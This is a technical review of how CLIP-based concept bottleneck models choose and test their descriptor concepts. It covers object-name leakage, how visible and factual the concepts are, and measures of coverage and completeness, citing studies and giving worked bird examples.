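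Concepts often contain object names. Menon and Vondrick suggest showing GPT-3 an example answer whose first item is "four-limbed primate", and they report the descriptor "large, stocky cat" for the jaguar. For a dataset of car models, Roth and colleagues print descriptors such as "Acura logo on the front grille" and "signature BMW kidney grille". A logo is visible, but it identifies the make without describing the car, and it doesn't distinguish one BMW from another. On that dataset, adding the descriptors lowered accuracy from 58.5 to 57.1 percent with the smaller CLIP model. Roth and colleagues suspect that generic brand descriptors pushed related car models too close together.

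Zang and colleagues had crowdsourcing workers check finished concept lists for such phrases. For each of three methods, the workers judged 100 randomly chosen concepts per dataset, with three workers per concept and a majority vote. They judged 65.5 percent of LaBo's concepts to be category-agnostic, compared with 82.3 percent for LM4CV and 92.3 percent for Zang and colleagues' own method, which draws its concepts from image captions. In a separate task, they judged 66.8, 73.8 and 85.5 percent of the concepts, respectively, to be visual.

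According to the description of the experiment, the workers judged whether a concept contained a class name, which is a narrower question than "category-agnostic" suggests. A phrase like "trunk and tusks" would presumably count as category-agnostic, although it fits only one kind of animal. The count therefore doesn't show how many phrases imply the object without naming it.

LaBo's result is odd even as a count of names. Its string matching should leave few exact names, yet the workers found a name in about a third of its concepts. They may have also counted partial names and family names, such as "member of the daisy family". If so, they were partly using their own standard for what counts as a name. Pairs of workers agreed on 69.4 percent of their judgements across the whole human evaluation, so they may have applied different standards.

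The results are also less general than the phrase "averages over all datasets" suggests. Zang and colleagues report 1,800 annotated items for these two questions. With three methods and 100 concepts per dataset, that corresponds to six datasets rather than the nine in the ablation. The percentages also fit six datasets, since 65.5 percent of 600 is a whole number and 65.5 percent of 900 is not. The difference in class names between the new method and LM4CV was not statistically significant on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, but the advantage over LaBo was significant on all six datasets.

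Counting the object names in a concept list gives every phrase equal weight, but the final classifier weights phrases differently. In the unfiltered CIFAR-10 list of Oikarinen and colleagues, the three near-copies of "car" would hardly change the percentage of object names, yet they dominated the explanation for "automobile". An audit should therefore also count the object names among the concepts with the largest contributions.

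Testing phrases that imply the object requires pictures that break the usual pairing of object and colour, such as a yellow aubergine or a purple lemon, because a string search or a human count of names is not enough. Gare and colleagues collected web images of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. Using the class names, CLIP identified 81.0 percent of the images in the ordinary test set but only 51.3 percent in the new collection, and it tended to confuse yellow aubergines with yellow things such as lemons. Gare and colleagues attribute the whole fall to colour, but their collection also contains sketches and drawings, so a change of style probably accounts for part of it. The errors still suggest that colour and object are closely linked in CLIP's space. A concept such as "bright yellow skin" may therefore score high partly because an image resembles a lemon.

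### Where the bias may come from

The captions in CLIP's training data usually name the main object and leave out most of what the picture shows. A photograph of a gull might have the caption "a gull on a pier", with nothing about its legs, bill or belly. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) calls this an information imbalance between image and text. The image encoder has to match its embedding to the caption without receiving the caption as input, so it does best by encoding what captions tend to mention, which is typically the object.

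To test this explanation, Schrodi and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled what the captions contained. The images show handwritten digits that vary in colour, size, stroke thickness, swelling and fractures. Each caption names the digit, which serves as the object, and lists a varying number of the other properties. For the same image, a full caption might be "1-thickening-swelling-fractures-large-blue" and a sparse one "1-blue". Only the captions changed, so any difference between the trained models had to come from them. They also trained CLIP models on real photographs with altered captions. They conclude that the imbalance causes object bias, because the caption of a given image is more likely to mention the object than its attributes.

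This fits the results for name removal. However, Schrodi and colleagues also examined 98 existing CLIP-like models and found that those with less object bias were not necessarily better at recognising attributes. A builder therefore can't assume that a CLIP model with low object bias will score "yellow legs" accurately.

Training on longer captions may not remove the bias toward object names. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that long captions, whether written by people or language models, usually open with a one-sentence summary. Training on them concentrates the model's attention on that sentence and weakens the match with the details that follow. The proposed remedy is to drop the summary during training and spread the learning over the rest of the caption. The finding may also apply to concept prompts, since "California gull, which has yellow legs" puts the name first and the attribute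 last. Reversing the order would be a simple way to test whether position contributes to the bias.

A rival account locates the trouble in the geometry of CLIP's space, so that better captions could not remove it. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, set out conditions that an ideal space would have to meet and argue that no space based on cosine similarity can meet them all. One condition for recognising objects is that two pictures of the same object with different attributes lie closer together than pictures of different objects:

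i(x_a) · i(x_b) > i(x_a) · i(y)

Here i(x_a) is the embedding of an image of object x with attribute a, and y is another object. So the embedding of a gull with yellow legs must be closer to that of a gull with pink legs than to that of a tern. In this sense, giving objects some priority over attributes is part of what makes a space good for classification.

Their impossibility result concerns the pairing of attributes with objects. They argue that the embedding of a picture with two objects must be a weighted sum of the embeddings for each object. Such a space cannot both represent the objects and record which attribute belongs to which, as is needed to distinguish a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball. The argument is less conclusive than a proof usually is, because they assume that the embedding of two objects lies exactly where its similarity to both, minus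 its similarity to everything else, is greatest. Their stated condition requires only that it be closer to those two objects than to others.

The caption account is the better supported explanation of the bias towards names, because Schrodi and colleagues changed the captions and observed the effect. The geometric account is more relevant to pictures with several objects, such as a gull and a tern on the same beach, where the model has to match "yellow legs" to the right bird. Both accounts could apply to the same model.

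### What the descriptors contribute on their own

Descriptors alone reach 22.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, more than 200 times the 0.1 percent expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The phrases clearly match something in the pictures.

The margin over chance depends heavily on the dataset. Descriptors alone beat chance by a factor of about 31 on CIFAR-100 and about 11 on birds, but only by 3.6 on food, 2.4 on pets and 1.6 on aircraft. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 contain many classes that look nothing alike, so a rough description rules out most of them. The 5.3 percent accuracy on birds is what someone would get by narrowing 200 species down to 19 and then guessing. The descriptors therefore carry some information about the species, but too little to justify an explanation of why a bird is one kind of gull and not another.

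Some of the margin may also come from names within the descriptors. Removing the class name from the prompt still leaves phrases such as "four-limbed primate" and "large, stocky cat". Gare and colleagues obtained their figure of 15.5 percent using the descriptors as Menon and Vondrick had released them. A test of attributes alone would have to remove these phrases too.

Other features of the test make the descriptors look worse than they are. Many attributes are common to several classes, so even a perfect detector of white bellies could not identify a species from that attribute alone. Low accuracy without names can therefore result from a list that doesn't distinguish the classes, as well as from CLIP failing to detect the attributes. Removing the name also removes the sense of scale that Menon and Vondrick wanted to keep. A fairer test would use the same general word in every prompt, as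 in "a bird with a long tail", to supply context without favouring any of the 200 species.

Gare and colleagues tried to rule out two other explanations for the collapse: that CLIP cannot score attributes without a class name, and that GPT-3's descriptors are too few and too generic. They used labelled images to choose new descriptors for each class from the same pool, and accuracy without names rose from 15.5 to 19.4 percent. The pool therefore contained better phrases than those GPT-3 had assigned to the classes. Either explanation could still be a partial cause, because accuracy remained 40 points below the result with names.

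*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) provides direct evidence that CLIP detects some attributes. It presents a method for mapping which parts of an image contribute to its match with a text. For phrases such as "red object", the maps highlight the right object fairly well. They are less reliable for shape and material, and poor for relative size and position. A list of colours is therefore likely to work better than a list of shapes, and "larger than other gulls" is a poor concept for CLIP even if it is true.

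Menon and Vondrick's examples also show that descriptors can affect CLIP's results. They added pictures of two things that became widely known only after CLIP's training: the word game Wordle and the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal. Searching by descriptors, they found all the pictures of both among the top ten results. Searching by name, they found none for Wordle and one in ten for the ship. Despite naming the lion, the prompt "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" returned two Chow Chow dogs among its ten best matches. They suggest this was partly because of the dogs' golden fur. These are a few selected cases in which the name was unfamiliar or the attribute was striking.

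Gare and colleagues propose that anyone who claims interpretability for descriptor prompts should report accuracy without class names. Measuring it requires no training and no human labels beyond those for the classes. The figure is most useful when it is reported beside the chance level and the result for shuffled descriptors, and when the phrases have first been searched for names. Models with a trained final classifier need more care, because their weights are learned from labelled images and can use any regularity in the scores. On the birds, with the same CLIP model, Zang and colleagues measured 79.7 percent for a LaBo bottleneck of 200 concepts, none with the species name added in front. Because that bottleneck was trained, its accuracy is not a substitute for the 5.3 percent that untrained averaging gives.

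## Testing whether concepts are visible and true

A phrase can avoid naming the object and still be useless in an explanation. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues) gives the example of "found in some parts of Africa", a language model's descriptor of the passionflower, which is non-visual and so can't be checked in a photograph. Anyone auditing a concept set has to ask whether each phrase is visible, whether it is true of the class, whether it is true of the photograph beside it, and whether it helps distinguish the class from others. Each question needs different evidence, so a check that answers one may not answer the others.

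### Four ways a phrase can fail

Non-visual phrases often look harmless because they are true. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found "loud music" and "location" among the concepts of Label-free CBM. Yang and colleagues list, among LaBo's top three concepts for the Arctic tern, that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia, which is correct. Some phrases are only partly visual, such as LaBo's "long, slender antennae that it uses to smell and touch" for the ant, where a picture can show the antennae but not what they are used for.

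Other phrases describe the class incorrectly. LaBo's top three phrases for the horned lark include both a black head "with a white horn on each side" and a "black horn on each side of their head". The bird's horns are small black feather tufts, so the first phrase is false.

A descriptor that GPT-3 wrote accurately for one class can become a false concept for another, because the final classifier can give any concept weight for any class. In one LaBo model, the top three concepts for "horse" include "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which GPT-3 presumably wrote about a truck. He et al. show a similar case in CDM, another model built on GPT-3's phrases, where the top three concepts for the polar bear include "referees" and "a note from Santa". Checking the descriptors alone would miss these errors, so the builder also has to check pairs of concept and class after training.

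A phrase can also be true of the class but false of the image. "Red" describes strawberries, but not the colourless line drawings of strawberries that Gare and colleagues discussed. Fang and colleagues describe a hairdressing scene that Label-free CBM classified correctly. The model's explanation included "the sound of blow dryer", which is non-visual, and "leather material", although the picture showed no leather. A leather chair might well appear in other pictures of the same class. Fang and colleagues point out that a user can't tell from the text alone whether the model's "leather material" concept matches what a person would mean by the phrase.

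Finally, a phrase can be true and visible but irrelevant. The model that He and colleagues propose lists "white enclosure" among its top three concepts for the polar bear, presumably because many of the photographs come from zoos, but an enclosure isn't a feature of the animal. Fang and colleagues report that their own model classified pictures of baseball as soccer because it linked soccer with "grass", which appears in pictures of both sports.

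| Failure | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-visual | "loud music" | The phrase |
| False of the class | "a white horn on each side", for the horned lark | The phrase and a reliable description of the class |
| True of the class, false of the image | "red", for a line drawing of a strawberry | The phrase and the image |
| True and visible, but irrelevant | "white enclosure", for the polar bear | The phrase, the image and images of rival classes |

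Lists written by people need the same checks. Selvaraj and colleagues prefer expert-defined concepts partly because they believe this ensures that every concept is visible in the image. But one of their datasets, Animals with Attributes 2, includes "smelly", "fast" and "fierce" among its 85 attributes. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, CLIP's eight highest-scoring concepts included "hooves", "tusks" and "horns", visible features that chimpanzees lack. After Selvaraj and colleagues trained the scores on some of the human labels, the top eight included "fast", "strong" and "smelly". The explanation was more accurate, but a reader still could not check much of it against the photograph.

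### Asking people to match phrases to images

Yang and colleagues designed a human test with two measures. Factuality asks whether a concept describes images of its class. Groundability asks whether people agree with the images that CLIP ranks highest for the concept. If CLIP ranks both circles and stripes high for "usually round", for example, the phrase does not describe what CLIP is measuring. The procedure has six steps:

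1. Train the model and pick 20 classes at random from each dataset.
2. For each class, take the five concepts with the largest weights in the final classifier.
3. For factuality, show an annotator the phrase with ten images of the class, mixed with two control images from other classes.
4. For groundability, use the ten images in the dataset that CLIP scores highest for the phrase instead of the ten class images.
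5. Ask the annotator to select every image with a part or aspect that the phrase describes. The annotator can also mark the phrase as non-visual, nonsensical or containing unknown vocabulary.
6. Collect three annotations per phrase.

The two measures for a concept c are then

Factuality(c) = (number of images selected) / (k images of the class)

Groundability(c) = (number of images selected) / (k images that CLIP ranks highest for c)

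where k is 10, except that factuality for the flowers uses 8 because some species had too few images. The design gives 100 concepts per dataset, although two of the datasets are too small for that. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and the skin-lesion dataset has seven, so five concepts per class gives at most 50 and 35. In total, 477 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Pairs of annotators agreed on 69.8 percent of their judgements.

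The control images help detect people who click at random, but they also cause some honest answers to be discarded. Yang and colleagues discarded an annotation if it included a control image, unless all the annotators for that concept had also selected one. This removed 18 percent of the annotations. If the phrase is "white belly" and a control image happens to show another bird with a white belly, a careful annotator will select it and can lose the whole annotation. Using control images that clearly lack the attribute would avoid this problem in future tests.

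The table gives results in percent for ten datasets and the average over all eleven, including ImageNet. "Selected" concepts are those chosen by LaBo, which favours discriminability and coverage. "Random" concepts are drawn at random from the same candidates.

| Dataset | Factuality, selected | Factuality, random | Groundability, selected | Groundability, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 33.1 | 27.1 | 11.0 | 21.5 |
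| Aircraft | 11.6 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 13.7 |
| Skin lesions | 15.1 | 9.6 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| Satellite images | 14.8 | 16.4 | 13.9 | 17.9 |
| Flowers | 11.5 | 18.6 | 9.5 | 21.5 |
| Birds | 28.0 | 23.1 | 15.6 | 23.1 |
| Actions | 37.8 | 37.2 | 8.1 | 29.9 |
| Textures | 23.9 | 25.3 | 8.9 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 5.7 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.5 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| Average of 11 | 24.0 | 22.8 | 14.1 | 22.5 |

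If the bottom row is a plain mean, ImageNet's factuality must be about 51 percent and its groundability about 35 percent, far above the averages for the other datasets. Yang and colleagues also compared GPT-3's phrases on ImageNet with human-written text from Wikipedia and the lexical database WordNet, and GPT-3's phrases scored higher on both measures.

A true concept can still score low on factuality, so an average of 24 percent does not mean that 76 percent of the concepts are false. If the legs are visible in six of ten photographs of the California gull, "yellow legs" can score at most 0.6, even though it is true of the species. The Arctic tern's breeding range should score 0 because it is non-visual, and "black cap" should score 0 for the California gull because it is false. The score alone doesn't separate these cases, so the test needs the option to mark a phrase as non-visual.

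Factuality also doesn't measure whether a concept helps distinguish classes. "Has wings" might score 1.0 for every bird in the dataset. A simple extension would be to score the same phrase on images of the most similar class and compare the two scores. "Yellow legs" should score much higher for the California gull than for the western gull, which has pink legs, while "white belly" should score about the same for both.

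### Why specific concepts score worse with CLIP

Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two measures. Their selection method produces more varied and specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to match to the right images. In the table, groundability is lower for the selected concepts in nine of the ten datasets, and on actions it falls from 29.9 to 8.1 percent. Factuality is higher for the selected concepts in only five of the ten datasets, and without ImageNet the averages are nearly equal, at 21.3 and 20.9 percent.

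Yang and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that CLIP has trouble with composite concepts, which combine several properties. The measure itself may also account for part of the loss. "Brown" can describe ten images in almost any dataset, but "black line running through yellow face" describes very few birds. If only six images in the dataset show that pattern, even a perfect ranking must fill the other four of the top ten places with wrong images, so groundability cannot exceed 0.6. Where the number m of matching images is known, dividing by the smaller of k and m would remove this penalty. The bird dataset's attribute labels would allow a rough version of this correction.

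The final classifier's starting weights also affect factuality. LaBo normally begins training with high weights between each class and the phrases that GPT-3 wrote about it. When Yang and colleagues started from random weights instead, average factuality fell from 24.0 to 14.1 percent, while groundability rose from 14.1 to 20.2 percent. Factuality probably fell because the classifier then connects classes more often with phrases written about other classes, as with the horse and its cargo bed. CLIP may easily find a cargo bed in a picture of a truck, so the phrase can have high groundability and still be false of the horse.

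### Five percent non-visual, or a third?

Two studies estimated how many of LaBo's concepts a photograph could show. Annotators for Yang and colleagues marked 4.8 percent as non-visual, on average over the eleven datasets. Zang and colleagues counted 66.8 percent as visual, which leaves about a third non-visual. The figures are compatible because the studies defined and counted non-visual concepts differently.

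Yang and colleagues gave annotators an optional "non-visual" box to tick if a phrase seemed unsuitable for picking out images. Annotators who were unsure could leave it empty, and a concept counted as non-visual only if at least two of the three annotators ticked it. Zang and colleagues tested visibility in a separate task, so their workers had to decide about every phrase.

Yang and colleagues also gave annotators two other options that they could choose for non-visual phrases. Annotators marked 8.0 percent of the concepts as nonsensical and 10.2 percent as containing unknown vocabulary. The instructions illustrated unknown vocabulary with "member of the genus lilium and the family liliaceae", which is also non-visual. A worker who could only answer "visual" or "not visual" would probably reject that phrase. If no concept falls into more than one category, these two and the non-visual category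 total 23.0 percent, which is much closer to a third. Split votes could hide more such concepts, since a concept passes if one annotator calls it non-visual and another calls it nonsensical.

The two studies also sampled concepts differently. Yang and colleagues tested the five most heavily weighted concepts per class, while Zang and colleagues drew concepts at random from the finished lists. Heavily weighted concepts are not always visible, however. Yang and colleagues print the top three concepts for four flower species, and six of these twelve phrases give a name, a plant family or an appearance in art. The choice of datasets probably matters too. Yang and colleagues' larger study included skin lesions, satellite images, textures and actions, while the count by Zang and colleagues appears to cover only six datasets.

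Accounting for low image quality would make the disagreement larger. In CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, annotators marked "small and black" and "blue nose and tail" as non-visual, although both phrases describe visible properties. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution. Such mistakes raise the 4.8 percent, so the share of concepts that annotators understood and correctly recognised as non-visual must be lower.

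The higher figure is more useful to a builder because a reader gains nothing from a phrase that uses unknown words or makes no sense, whichever category it falls under. Based on these results, a builder could reasonably expect between a quarter and a third of an uninspected LaBo list to be unusable in an explanation.

### A much-cited example and the study behind it

Selvaraj and colleagues cite a study by Fang and colleagues on nonfactual and irrelevant concepts. The study illustrates the problem with a concept set for the blue grosbeak, a small songbird, which contains non-factual, non-visual and irrelevant descriptions but lacks "blue wing", an important clue. This example shows that the defects occur together in a real list, but not how common they are.

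Fang and colleagues gave 27 people an online questionnaire with eight cases from the action and texture datasets. For each case, the participants ranked explanations from three models: Label-free CBM, LaBo and a new model that learns its concepts from images and then finds words for them. The scores are based on how often the participants ranked each model first. The new model scored 0.853 for groundability, and its factuality score was 0.275 higher than that of Label-free CBM.

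These scores cannot be compared with those of Yang and colleagues, even though two of the measures have the same names:

| Measure | Yang and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Does the phrase describe images of its class? | Does the text fit the correct label? |
| Groundability | Does the phrase describe the images that CLIP ranks highest for it? | Does the text fit the content of the image being explained? |

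Fang and colleagues' version of groundability is better suited to finding phrases that are true of the class but false of the image, because participants judge the text against one particular image. But a ranking is only relative, so a model can come first in every case and still show false phrases if the other two are worse. The study also used only eight cases, none of which showed a bird, so it doesn't test the kind of image used to introduce the problem.

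In the earlier study of LaBo, 477 people did the annotation, and four people timed the task so that Yang and colleagues could set the pay. Fang and colleagues appear to have misread this, because they present their own 27 participants as an improvement on four.

LaBo's explanation of the hairdressing image used 1,005 concepts, too many for people to realistically check by hand. Testing the five with the largest weights covers only a small part of such an explanation.

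### Automated checks

The size of the lists is a strong reason to automate the work. Srivastava and colleagues do this with Grounding DINO, a model that searches an image for whatever a text describes and draws boxes around what it finds. For each training image, they give the detector the candidate phrases for the image's own class. Every box comes with a confidence t, and they keep only boxes for which t exceeds a threshold T. The final concept set is

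S̃ = {s : at least one training image has a box for s with t > T}

The surviving boxes also serve as concept labels. A photograph of a gull is labelled "yellow legs" only if the detector finds them in that photograph, so a gull whose legs are hidden in deep water should not get the label.

Requiring only one box in the whole training set is a weak filter for the list, though. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class. If the detector wrongly found an absent feature in one image out of every thousand, and these errors were independent, a false phrase would stay on the list about 72 percent of the time. It might do little damage, since it would label only a few images. Object names could also weaken the filter, because a detector given "nocturnal bird" might simply draw a box around the bird. Removing general nouns before the search would make the filter stricter but give the detector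 less context.

He and colleagues use CLIP to filter concepts. They start from common English words instead of descriptors and compare them with images related to each class, including cropped and rotated copies. They treat words with low similarity as non-visual and words that rarely match as irrelevant. Yet "common bird" is among their top three concepts for the brambling, a type of finch. A photograph can't show that a species is common, but captions may well mention it. When CLIP both filters and scores the concepts, it can make the same mistake at both stages.

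Gong and colleagues use Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to describe the pictures that most strongly activate a feature of the image encoder. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then summarises the descriptions as candidate concepts and scores them. It should give high scores only to concepts that are visually identifiable, help to distinguish classes and avoid shortcuts such as the background. These criteria cover visibility and relevance more directly than any filter based on similarity.

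But DeepSeek-V3 works from text, so it cannot check a phrase against the image or correct a wrong description. It also scores a concept's value for the task as a whole, so the final classifier can still attach the concept to the wrong class. Some of the printed explanations suggest this happens. "Red and yellow flowers" is among the top three concepts for the purple coneflower, and "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" is the first for the Tibetan terrier, a dog without stripes. Another surviving phrase, "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", contains the scientific name of the passion flower's genus.

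Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations from five datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. The volunteers judged whether the concepts were visually identifiable, described the image faithfully and had a causal link to the prediction. Overall, they rated the full method higher than the same method without the filter, and higher than concepts written without access to images. The ratings for visibility and faithfulness are useful evidence because the volunteers could see the image. The causal rating is weaker evidence because someone who sees only an image, a prediction and a few phrases can judge whether the reason sounds plausible, but not whether the model used it.

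Gong and colleagues acknowledge that general models may poorly describe specialised images, such as those of skin tumours. A multimodal judge may also rely on what it learned about the class in training instead of on the image. If the prompt says that a line drawing shows a strawberry, the judge may accept "red" because strawberries are usually red. Leaving the class name out of the prompt would reduce that risk. A builder could also pair an image-level judge with a class-level check like that of Jiang and colleagues, which could reject "cargo bed" as a concept for horses.

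Whatever judge a builder uses, they should compare a sample of its decisions with those of people who can see the images, and count both the false concepts it accepts and the true ones it rejects. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs of phrase and image are false, and that the judge rejects 80 of these but also rejects 45 of the 900 true ones. Only 20 of the remaining 875 pairs, or 2.3 percent, are false, but 45 of the 125 rejected pairs, or 36 percent, are true. If many of these rejected true pairs involve the same few attributes, such as small marks that the judge fails to detect, the filter will also remove attributes that distinguish similar species.

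## Measuring which visual attributes are missing

A filter that rejects true attributes leaves gaps in the list. A builder can find these gaps only by comparing the list with something outside it. Researchers have used three such comparisons, and "coverage" can mean any of them.

LaBo's coverage term measures how well the chosen phrases represent the other candidates in CLIP's embedding space. Thoroughness compares an explanation with the important attributes visible in the photograph. Completeness depends on whether the scores for the listed concepts are enough to predict the class.

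### How the three measures disagree

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined completeness for a network f that someone has already trained. The first part of the network turns an image x into features, and the remaining layers h turn features into class probabilities. Let v(x) be the concept scores, y the true class and g a mapping that tries to rebuild the features from the scores. The completeness of the concepts is

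η = (sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a_r) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a_r)

where a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. The numerator uses the best g available. A set of concepts scores 0 if it predicts the class no better than guessing, and 1 if it does as well as the whole network. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network to serve as g.

Their example shows how much one missing attribute can matter. Suppose a class depends on whether an odd number of ten attributes are present, and each is independently present half the time. A list of nine of these attributes covers 90 percent of them, but its completeness is 0, because the tenth always determines whether the total is odd or even. Few real classes follow such a rule, though two similar species come close when a single mark separates them.

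A list can also be complete without being thorough. "Yellow legs" is enough to tell a California gull from a western gull if those are the only choices, even if the photograph shows a dozen other attributes. Spread can differ from both measures. "Yellow legs" and "pink legs" differ by one word, so their text embeddings probably lie close together, and adding the second phrase would increase spread only slightly.

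Completeness doesn't require concepts that people can name. In a summary with the same title, Yeh and Ravikumar (2020) report that, under certain assumptions, completeness leads to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. These directions usually have no obvious name. Yeh and colleagues add that if the concepts are highly complete but incoherent, the network may be relying on something hard to explain.

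Random concepts can classify well if there are enough of them, and Shang and colleagues work out how many phrases are enough when CLIP does the scoring. Let f now stand for CLIP's embedding of an image, a vector of d numbers, and let W be the matrix whose N rows are the phrase embeddings. The concept scores are c = W f. If W has rank d, which takes at least d phrases, then

f = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ c

and a linear final classifier can recover everything in the embedding, whatever the phrases mean. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 model, d is 512, far below the 10,000 phrases in LaBo's default list for the birds. At the other extreme, eight yes-or-no concepts could in principle tell 200 species apart, since 2⁸ is 256. Shang and colleagues suggest a list length between these two limits.

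A classifier trained on human labels gives a better test of completeness than one trained on CLIP's scores, because its only inputs are the labelled attributes. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats the 112 expert attributes of the bird dataset as complete because they predict the species perfectly. Perfect prediction is weaker evidence of completeness if the labels are majority votes within each species, as in the work of Koh and colleagues, because it then requires only that no two species have identical labels.

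*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses labels for individual images and tests 80 sets of 50 attributes. The sets score between 0.597 and 0.863 on a normalised scale, where higher values mean more information about the species is missing. Each set is less than half as long as the expert list, which must account for some of the gap. Labels for individual images also record less because they leave out whatever isn't visible in the photograph.

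### What people found missing

Zang and colleagues measured precision and thoroughness with human annotators on six datasets. They chose 100 random images from each dataset and used only images that the model had classified correctly. For each image, they took the concepts that contributed most to the prediction, five for ImageNet and the bird dataset and three for the others. Three annotators judged each item, and the majority decided.

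For precision, the annotators marked which of these top concepts described the image. For thoroughness, a language model listed attributes the class might have, and the annotators selected those they could see in the image. Thoroughness is the share of these selected attributes that the top concepts covered.

A hypothetical photograph illustrates the two measures. It shows a California gull standing behind a post that hides its wingtips, and the model's top five concepts for it are "yellow legs", "white belly", "webbed feet", "black cap" and "coastal bird".

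| Attribute | Proposed by the language model | Visible | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow legs | yes | yes | yes |
| White belly | yes | yes | yes |
| Grey back | yes | yes | no |
| Yellow bill | yes | yes | no |
| Dark eyes | yes | yes | no |
| Black wingtips | yes | no | no |
| Red and black marks on the bill | no | yes | no |

The legs, the belly and the webbed feet are right, so precision is 3/5, or 60 percent. The reference list contains the five attributes that the language model proposed and the annotators could see. The top concepts cover two of them, so thoroughness is 2/5, or 40 percent. The marks on the bill do not count as missing, because the language model never proposed them. If an annotator had added them, thoroughness would have been 2/6, or 33 percent. The study's main weakness is that its reference list depends on a language model's proposals, so it can omit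 the same attributes as a concept list from a similar model.

Zang and colleagues give these figures, in percent:

| Dataset and method | Precision | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, list from a language model alone | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| Birds, list chosen with CLIP as well | 67.3 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, list chosen with CLIP, original CLIP scores | 44.0 | 49.6 |
| ImageNet, list chosen with CLIP, fine-tuned CLIP scores | 65.7 | 71.9 |

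They present the two rows for birds as evidence for choosing concepts with both models. Their method keeps only candidates for which CLIP's scores agree with a language model's judgement. For the comparison list, they drew concepts at random from the language model's output.

However, the choice of concepts probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Alongside the higher scores for the birds, Zang and colleagues report an interpretability score of 44.6. This score measures accuracy after replacing CLIP's scores with a language model's beliefs about each class. Elsewhere they report the same score for the birds after fine-tuning CLIP, and 25.5 before. The rise in thoroughness from 27.0 to 71.0 therefore seems to include the effect of fine-tuning. On ImageNet, fine-tuning alone raised thoroughness by 22.3 points.

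Fine-tuning affects thoroughness without adding phrases to the list, so the measure depends on more than the list. An attribute can be missing from the top five because it isn't on the list, because CLIP gave it a low score, or because the final classifier gave it a low weight. Only the first is a gap in the list, so a builder should check whether the full list includes each attribute that annotators find missing.

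The reference lists also seem to be short. If every correct concept in the top five matches one attribute on a reference list of m attributes, then precision divided by thoroughness equals m/5. All four rows of the table give an m between 4.4 and 4.7. The total of about 3,000 thoroughness judgements, or five per image, is consistent with this. A thoroughness of 71 percent for the birds would then mean matching three or four attributes per photograph, while a field guide lists many more for most species.

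Accuracy is a poor indicator of low thoroughness. On the bird dataset, the list from the language model alone reached 68.5 percent accuracy, compared with 83.4 percent for the full method. After subtracting chance, the list had 82 percent of the full method's accuracy but only 38 percent of its thoroughness. With 400 concepts, LaBo and LM4CV came within three points of the full method's accuracy on the bird dataset, but their precision and thoroughness were significantly lower on all six datasets.

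A stricter version of the study would let annotators add their own attributes or start from a field guide. It would also include misclassified images, because a sample of correct predictions leaves out any photograph where a missing attribute caused the model to mistake one gull for another.

### When the deciding attribute is absent

*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* includes a set of bird descriptions arranged by body part. One entry puts the California, herring and western gulls in the same group, with phrases such as "mid-gray mantle over clean white underparts". Suppose that a concept list contains only these shared phrases, with nothing about the legs. For any image, the final classifier's preference for the California gull over the western gull is

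difference = Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ,California − wᵢ,western) + constant

where aᵢ is the score of concept i and the w terms are its weights for the two species. If the scores recorded only whether each attribute was present, photographs of both species would have the same scores, and the difference would be the same for all of them. The model would have to give every such photograph the same label. With equal numbers of each species, it would be right half the time, whatever the weights.

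CLIP's scores are continuous, though, so a score such as "white belly" can still leak information that separates the two species. A missing attribute can make the model confuse two species or predict the right one for the wrong reason. Counting the errors for each pair of species detects only the confusion.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used drawings of robots to test the effect of a missing concept. They set the rule that assigns each robot to one of two types, so they knew which body parts mattered. The rule depended partly on whether the feet were pointy or flat, and the feet came in ten varieties. The training images showed six of these, and the incomplete concept list had a concept for each of the six. In the test set, 40 percent of the robots had one of the other four varieties, so every foot concept on the list was false for them.

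To rule out detection errors, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced all the predicted concept values with the true ones. The bottleneck with the incomplete list then correctly classified 77 percent of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92 percent of the rest. With the full list, the figures were 91 and 93 percent. Accuracy on robots with unfamiliar feet stayed above chance because other body parts also helped identify the type. On the whole test set, the bottleneck with true concept values reached 85.7 percent with the incomplete list and 92.0 percent with the full one, while an ordinary network reached 88 percent.

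They also tried three designs that pass extra image information to the classifier, but none beat the ordinary network with the incomplete list. In one design, a new classifier could recover the unfamiliar foot shapes from the model's internal data with 99 percent accuracy, so the data contained the information in a form that the original classifier had not learned to use.

Robots with known rules are much simpler than birds, so the size of these losses may be different for birds. The mechanism should still apply, because no correction can supply an attribute that isn't on the list.

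### Asking about each part

The simplest remedy is to ask the language model better questions. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* argues that asking for the attributes of a whole object can miss some of them. Its method first prompts for the object's visible parts (for a bird, the body, head, neck, beak, tail, wing, leg and eye) and then for several visual features of each part. It then removes near-duplicates and ranks the remaining concepts by how well a vision-language model's scores agree with a language model's judgement.

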